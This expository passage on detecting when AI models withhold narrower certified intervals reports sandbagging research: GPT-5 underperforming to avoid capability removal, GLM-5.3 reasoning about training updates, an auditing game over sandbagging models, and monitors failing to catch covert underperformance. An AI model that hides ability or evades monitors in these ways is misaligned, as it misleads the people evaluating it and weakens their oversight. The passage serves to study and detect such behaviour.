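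In group-relative training, making the reference stricter often has no effect on later answers, because normalization cancels the change when the bonus is linear and every answer is valid. The change can still matter if the reward has caps or thresholds, or if invalid answers get a fixed reward.

The incentive to hold back arises when an episode's reward is the sum of the rewards for several submissions. An agent might work on a question for hours, submitting each interval it finds and receiving a reward each time. Under the fraction rule, an episode in which the agent happens to submit 0.21 before 0.06 earns 1.29, while one that goes straight to 0.06 earns 0.88. Training would then reinforce submitting the wider interval first, even if the agent didn't plan to do so or know that the record moves. Giving a single reward for the narrowest interval at the end of the episode avoids this. So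 does giving the logarithmic reward for each improvement, provided that the record doesn't affect other questions within the same episode.

The people who run a model may have an incentive to hold back results even when the model doesn't. A company that competes for prizes over several rounds can save a certificate for a later round, however its model was trained.

A model might also connect episodes by reasoning about what will happen after the current one. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in tests to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly influenced its deceptive behaviour. This is similar to a factory hiding its capacity to avoid a harder target, except that GPT-5 was threatened with the loss of an ability.

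More recent evidence comes from *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report for the safety lab Apollo Research. While reading transcripts from standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3, Højmark and Newman noticed it occasionally reasoning that its outputs might become training data and shape future models. For example, it considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later, and it factored this into its decision. Nobody had prompted it to think about this, and the test environments did not mention training or future models.

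Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. They worry about it because a model with bad goals would need such reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals unchanged and pursue them afterwards. Their best guess is that it grew out of habits GLM-5.3 acquired during reinforcement learning, such as working out what would earn reward and whether it was being tested. OpenAI has seen one of its own models reason elaborately about whether it was being tested. By the end of training, it was sometimes hard to tell whether the model thought it was being trained.

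The report on GLM-5.3 shows that a model can look beyond the current episode without being asked to, but it doesn't show a model withholding good work to keep a target low. To do that, a model would have to care about rewards in other episodes and predict that the evaluator will change the reference. A model might instead reason about how training will change it, which can favour openness. If it expects training to reinforce whatever it does now, and wants its successors to be honest, it has a reason to submit its narrowest interval. In the examples Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted.

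The behaviour was observed in tests, but the ratchet effect would matter most during training. Højmark and Newman therefore recommend searching transcripts throughout training, rather than only testing the finished model. For width bonuses, the relevant transcripts are those in which a model proves a narrow bound, considers what the evaluator will do with it, and then submits a wider one.

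## Telling a withheld bound from one the model could not find

Suppose a model submits [0.28, 0.49] for the share of patients the drug helps, and somebody later certifies [0.28, 0.34]. The evaluator now knows that 0.15 of the submitted width was unnecessary. To show that the model withheld the narrower interval, the evaluator must also show that the model could have certified it when it answered, with the budget it had. If a later version of the model finds the interval, or the same version finds it with twice the time, that does not show the original model could have certified it within its original budget.

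Withholding, as we use the term, need not be deliberate. A model may stop early with most of its budget unspent, or the instructions may not have made clear that narrower intervals earn more. A model that finds the narrow interval in three attempts out of ten may also miss it by chance. Withholding is deliberate only if the model had the narrower interval, or knew how to get it, and chose to submit the wider one. AI researchers call this *sandbagging* when it happens on a test.

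### Changing the bonus or the budget

The simplest test is to ask the same model the same question again with a larger bonus. In our earlier example of early stopping, c units of work gave a width of 0.06 + 0.15/c, and each unit counted as a loss of 1 to the model. With a bonus of 100 per unit of width, the model stopped at 0.099, although its budget allowed ten units of work. With a bonus of 400, it would continue to 0.079. The budget is the same in both cases, so the model could have certified the narrower interval the first time, and it withheld at least 0.019. The cause was low effort, since the model had not found the narrower interval when it submitted the wider one.

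An improvement after a budget increase is weaker evidence of withholding, because it suggests that the model was short of resources. If the model had only three units of work, it would use all three and submit 0.11, the best it could do with that budget. With ten units, it would reach 0.099.

Repeating the question with each bonus helps to rule out luck, which a single run with each could not do. Suppose the model finds the narrow interval in 2 of 40 runs with the small bonus and in 12 of 40 with the large one. If the bonus made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise about three times in a thousand.

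Announcing a larger bonus also changes the prompt, and a model's answers can change with the wording for reasons unrelated to reward. The evaluator therefore needs comparison runs with an irrelevant message of similar length. The announcement can clarify the task by saying that narrower intervals earn more, but it must not give away the idea the model was supposed to find, for example by telling it to combine the trial with the records of free choice.

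If the larger bonus changes nothing, the model may still be withholding a bound, because keeping later targets easy may earn it more reward than a larger bonus on one question.

### Questions with known answers

The evaluator can also plant questions whose sharp width it has already computed. Bellot's program partialid can supply such questions. In one of his examples, the goal is to bound the share of people who would be employed if everybody received job training, assuming that training never causes anyone to lose a job. The program returns [0.557, 0.857] and certifies it as sharp. A model that submits this interval has withheld nothing. If it submits [0.5, 0.9], its interval is 0.1 wider than necessary, but the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model could have found a narrower one.

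The evaluator can learn more from planted questions by varying the circumstances in which it asks them. Suppose a model finds the sharp interval on 45 of 50 questions described as practice, but on only 10 of 50 equally hard questions when told that the results will set future targets. If the evaluator assigned the questions to the two groups at random, inability can't easily explain the difference. The difference would be good evidence that the model responds to the stakes, though the announcement might also have confused it.

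The results may not carry over to questions whose sharp width nobody knows. Bellot's criterion covers causal diagrams in which each group of variables linked by hidden causes has at most two such causes, so planted questions may be simpler than the rest. A model might also recognise the planted questions. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that a model could perform well on tasks whose answers are easy to verify and keep underperforming on others.

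Neuropsychologists have a test for suspected feigned memory loss that needs no such comparison. They ask the patient questions with two possible answers. A patient who remembers nothing gets about half right by guessing, so one who gets far fewer right must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. For intervals, the evaluator could ask the model whether values such as 0.31 or 0.40 are compatible with the data. On 100 such questions, guessing produces 35 or fewer correct answers only about twice in a thousand tries.

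*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour answers in certain positions rather than avoid the correct ones, so the test did not expose them. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), looks for that pattern of positions, but notes that a sophisticated model could in principle imitate an honest model's pattern as well as its accuracy. A score far below chance would still be strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but an ordinary score doesn't rule it out. The below-chance test also needs questions with fixed options to define a chance level, so it can't be applied to the width of an interval.

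Intervals from other models are easier to collect. If another model certifies [0.28, 0.34], the evaluator learns that a narrower interval exists, but not that the first model could have found it. Even a weaker model's success doesn't show this, because a weaker model can do unexpectedly well on a particular task. Taylor and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B, a small honest model, won or drew 97% of tic-tac-toe games against a perfect opponent, a surprisingly high rate compared with much larger models. The evaluator could show the first model the other's interval without the proof and ask for a certificate. Success would show that the first model can prove the bound once it knows the target, which may be much easier than discovering the bound itself.

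### Checking a model's answers against one another

A model's own answers are better evidence of its ability. For the drug question, the evaluator can ask about two related quantities:

- The *probability of necessity* is the share of patients who would not have recovered without the drug, among those who took it and recovered.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the share who would have recovered with the drug, among those who declined it and stayed ill.

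Both have sharp intervals that Tian and Pearl's formulas give, and we can also find them by counting. In the trial, 21% of patients recovered without the drug. The records show that 3% of patients declined it and recovered, so another 18% must have taken it but would have recovered anyway. At most 3% belong to the group who took it and stayed ill. So between 15% and 18% of patients took the drug, recovered, and would have recovered without it. Since 27% took it and recovered, the drug made the difference for between 9% and 12% of all patients in this group:

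probability of necessity: from 0.09/0.27 = 0.333 to 0.12/0.27 = 0.444

The other calculation works the same way. With the drug, 49% would recover, and 27% took it and did recover, so 22% declined it but would have recovered with it. At most 3% are patients who recovered anyway after declining. Between 19% and 22% of all patients therefore stayed ill but would have recovered with the drug:

probability of sufficiency: from 0.19/0.67 = 0.284 to 0.22/0.67 = 0.328

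Every patient the drug would help either took it and recovered or declined it and stayed ill. The share helped is therefore 0.27 times the probability of necessity plus 0.67 times the probability of sufficiency. Adding the lower ends of the two terms gives 0.09 + 0.19 = 0.28, and adding the upper ends gives 0.12 + 0.22 = 0.34.

If a model submits both intervals and then submits [0.28, 0.49] for the share helped, its answer is 0.15 wider than its own results imply. The evaluator can prove this without a search, because the two certificates and the weights together certify [0.28, 0.34]. The missing step takes only a few multiplications and additions, so a lack of budget is an unlikely explanation.

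It still doesn't prove intent. The model may not have noticed that the two groups together contain everyone the drug helps. It may have recognised a familiar question and used the usual formula for trials. If it answered the three questions in separate conversations, it couldn't see the first two answers when it wrote the third. If it answered the original question first, it may not yet have worked out the other two. The evaluator could give the model the two intervals and the weighting rule and ask again. If the model still submits 0.49, inability is an unlikely explanation, though the model could have misread the question.

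An even simpler check is to ask for the same quantity on a different scale. A share of 0.28 to 0.34 means treating between 2.9 and 3.6 patients for each one helped. If a model submits [2.9, 3.6] when asked for the number of patients, but [0.28, 0.49] when asked for the share, it has already proved the narrower interval in another unit.

A model can pass such a check and still be withholding. In the drug example, combining the intervals loses nothing, because one population attains both lower ends and another attains both upper ends. *The Missing Corner* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) studies cases where this fails. Suppose the data allow recovery rates of 0.3 without treatment and 0.5 with it, or 0.5 and 0.7, or any pair on the straight line between these. The treatment then always raises the rate by 0.2. But the separate ranges are [0.3, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.7], and subtracting the first from the second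 gives [0, 0.4]. That interval is valid, but the sharp width is zero. A model that knew the exact answer could submit [0, 0.4] without contradicting its other two answers.

Qi and Xiong show when an evaluator can rely on subtraction. They consider several sites, such as hospitals, that share the same mix of responses to treatment, and assume limits on how likely each type of patient is to receive it. Subtracting the separate intervals always gives the sharp interval if these limits are the same at every site, but if they differ, the result is too wide for some possible datasets. In one of their examples, the upper end is 0.04 too high. They also give a quick calculation that shows whether this happens for a particular dataset, so an evaluator can see how much a consistency check might miss.

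### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested several methods for detecting hidden ability on models for which the right answer was known. One team prepared five language models, and a second team had to identify the ones hiding ability. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, scored below their true ability on some tests, and the first team could restore their full ability to prove it. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were honest, but the first team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the second team. The second team could compare each model with a small one it knew to be honest.

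Under the rules, a model counted as sandbagging only if restoring its ability raised its score on some test by at least 10 percentage points. An honest model could score at most 5 points below the model it came from. Taylor and colleagues needed this second rule because they could not reliably verify that a model had lost an ability. An evaluator of intervals has the same difficulty in telling whether a model withheld a narrower bound or could not find one.

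In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows their estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an honest one.

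| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one test | 93% | 49% |

The investigators were right about one model in five in the first phase and two in five in the second. If they had called every model honest, they would have been right three times. They probably exaggerated their confidence, since the rules required extreme estimates, but they wrote that Cedar was the only model they would be confident deploying.

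The most successful method was training on a single correct demonstration. For each test, the investigators took one transcript in which a stronger model solved a task that the suspect had struggled with. They trained the suspect on it repeatedly and kept the version that scored best. Cedar's scores rose sharply, by amounts that closely matched how much it had been hiding on each test. The investigators ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises where Oak underperformed. When Taylor and colleagues tried it later, Oak gained about 35 points.

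One demonstration restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the investigators continued to suspect it. The small reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves from the demonstration.

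A model can also improve by more than it had been withholding. Oak gained 35 points on the hacking exercises but had been hiding only 13, so more than half of the gain came from something other than the restored ability. If a model's intervals narrow from 0.21 to 0.06 after training on a demonstration, an evaluator cannot conclude that the model had been withholding all 0.15 of that improvement.

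This problem would be severe for the drug question, because a demonstration would contain the idea of combining the trial with the records. A model that had never thought of it could learn it from the example, much as the models learned the winning moves at tic-tac-toe. Training on a question that requires a different idea would give better evidence, but Taylor and colleagues found that it doesn't always work. After training on one science question, Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 at tic-tac-toe, but Oak, which sandbagged only on the hacking exercises, gained nothing there from training on other tests. A coding demonstration also raised the honest reference model's score on reasoning tasks by 10 points, as much as a reasoning demonstration did.

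Nobody can demonstrate an interval for the autocorrelation constant C that is narrower than the record. Taylor and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning for tasks without demonstrations if somebody can judge the results. Certificates make that judgment easy here. But if a model withholds the same bound from every answer in a group, training has no narrow interval to reinforce. Someone would first have to get the model to produce one, perhaps by training it on a demonstration from a related problem.

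The other methods did worse, partly because honest models also behaved in ways that looked suspicious:

- **Prompts.** The investigators tried sixteen system prompts, some of which had no obvious bearing on the task, including Bible verses. Many raised honest models' scores by as much as they raised the sandbagging models' scores, or more. A message about a larger bonus could do the same, which is why that test needs a comparison group.
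- **Transcripts.** Cedar's contained nothing suspicious. Yet an AI agent that reviewed Baobab's concluded that its score of 49.9% was so close to half that it might be deliberate. Yew was a copy of the small reference model, padded to look larger. The investigators expected more from it and read its ordinary failures as signs of sandbagging.
- **Internal activity.** The investigators trained *probes*, simple formulas that read a model's internal activity, to tell when it was playing a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the investigators did not trust them enough to act on them.
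- **Noise.** After the game, Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the models' parameters, which can disrupt sandbagging. The best level of noise raised accuracy by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% on tasks where it wasn't, but the pattern was inconsistent.

In a practice game with simpler models, the investigators caught one of two sandbagging models and wrongly accused none of the honest ones. The main game was deliberately harder and had only one team of investigators and five models, so we can't derive general error rates from it. All the tests had clear right answers, and the sandbagging models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it. A model that decided for itself to withhold a bound might leave more traces or resist training better.

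### What a model's reasoning can reveal

A written chain of reasoning is the most direct evidence of intent. If a model proves [0.28, 0.34] and then writes out its reason for submitting [0.28, 0.49], we can rule out both inability and bad luck. Without the reasoning, it is hard to tell conclusively whether poor performance was intentional, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes.

OpenAI tested this by instructing GPT-6 Astra to underperform without being noticed. A second model that read Astra's reasoning caught few of its attempts, although it had caught nearly all of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts on a set of multiple-choice questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform covertly. The test doesn't show that Astra does this without being told to, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra was more likely than its predecessor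 to respect safety and security restrictions.

An evaluator can probably learn more from the reasoning when the bound is harder to prove. OpenAI also asked Astra to solve mathematical problems secretly while working on a programming task. These problems required long reasoning, and a monitor that could see both the reasoning and the actions always detected the secret work. A model that withheld an improved bound on C would probably leave similar evidence in its reasoning. But the drug question takes only a few lines of arithmetic. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, reported in the same system card, Astra had a time horizon of about 31 minutes on competition problems without writing down any reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. So Astra could plausibly find [0.28, 0.34] without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

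Apart from Apollo Research's findings on GPT-5, there is little evidence that recent models sandbag unprompted. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no instances of sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being prompted. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its evaluations, reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with.

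Such results are only as informative as the monitoring behind them. If a monitor that catches every case checks 1,000 independent answers and finds no sandbagging, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If the monitor catches only one case in ten, the limit rises to about 3%. Models may also behave better because they suspect a test. In an evaluation included in OpenAI's system card for Astra, Apollo Research found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

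### Why most flags may be wrong

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false accusations if few models withhold bounds. Suppose 5% of models withhold a bound, and a test flags 90% of those models and 20% of honest ones. Of 1,000 models, the test flags 45 of the 50 that withhold and 190 of the 950 that are honest. Only 45 of the 235 flags, or 19%, are correct.

Catching more of the withholders hardly helps, since only 21% of the test's flags would be right even if it caught all 50. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the test flagged 2% of honest models instead of 20%, 70% of its flags would be right. The result also depends on the share of models that withhold, which evaluators don't know. If 30% of models withheld instead of 5%, two thirds of the original test's flags would be right.

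An evaluator could require a model to fail two tests before accusing it of withholding. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and their errors were independent, about 40 withholders and 38 honest models would fail both, so just over half of the accusations would be right. But the errors are probably related, because an honest model that responds strongly to a new prompt may also respond strongly to a demonstration, and so fail both tests.

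### Responses that need no verdict

The evaluator can use a narrower interval without deciding why the model didn't submit it. Once [0.28, 0.34] has a valid certificate, a hospital can rely on it whether the model hid it, overlooked it or could not have found it. In the consistency test, the evaluator can calculate the interval from the model's other two answers and use it immediately.

Penalizing the inconsistency could deprive the evaluator of the narrow interval that exposed it, because a model that has not learned to combine the two answers can avoid the penalty by widening one of them. If it raises the upper end for the probability of sufficiency from 0.328 to 0.553, its answers imply an upper end of 0.49 for the share helped, and the inconsistency disappears. The model loses some of its bonus on that question, but a large enough penalty makes this worthwhile.

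Taylor and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the auditing game. For now, they recommend training models on demonstrations of the task to remove any sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. This also helps honest models that were underperforming for other reasons. If an evaluator of intervals does the same, a false alarm leads to some unnecessary training instead of an unjustified penalty.

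They still consider detection important, because developers need to know whether models are scheming and whether the training has worked. An evaluator deciding whether to rely on a model for questions like C, where no narrower interval is available for comparison, has the same need. In the meantime, an unreliable test can help decide where to search again. In the example with 1,000 models, repeating the search for the 235 flagged ones would cover 45 of the 50 that withhold, with less than a quarter of the searches needed to recheck every model.
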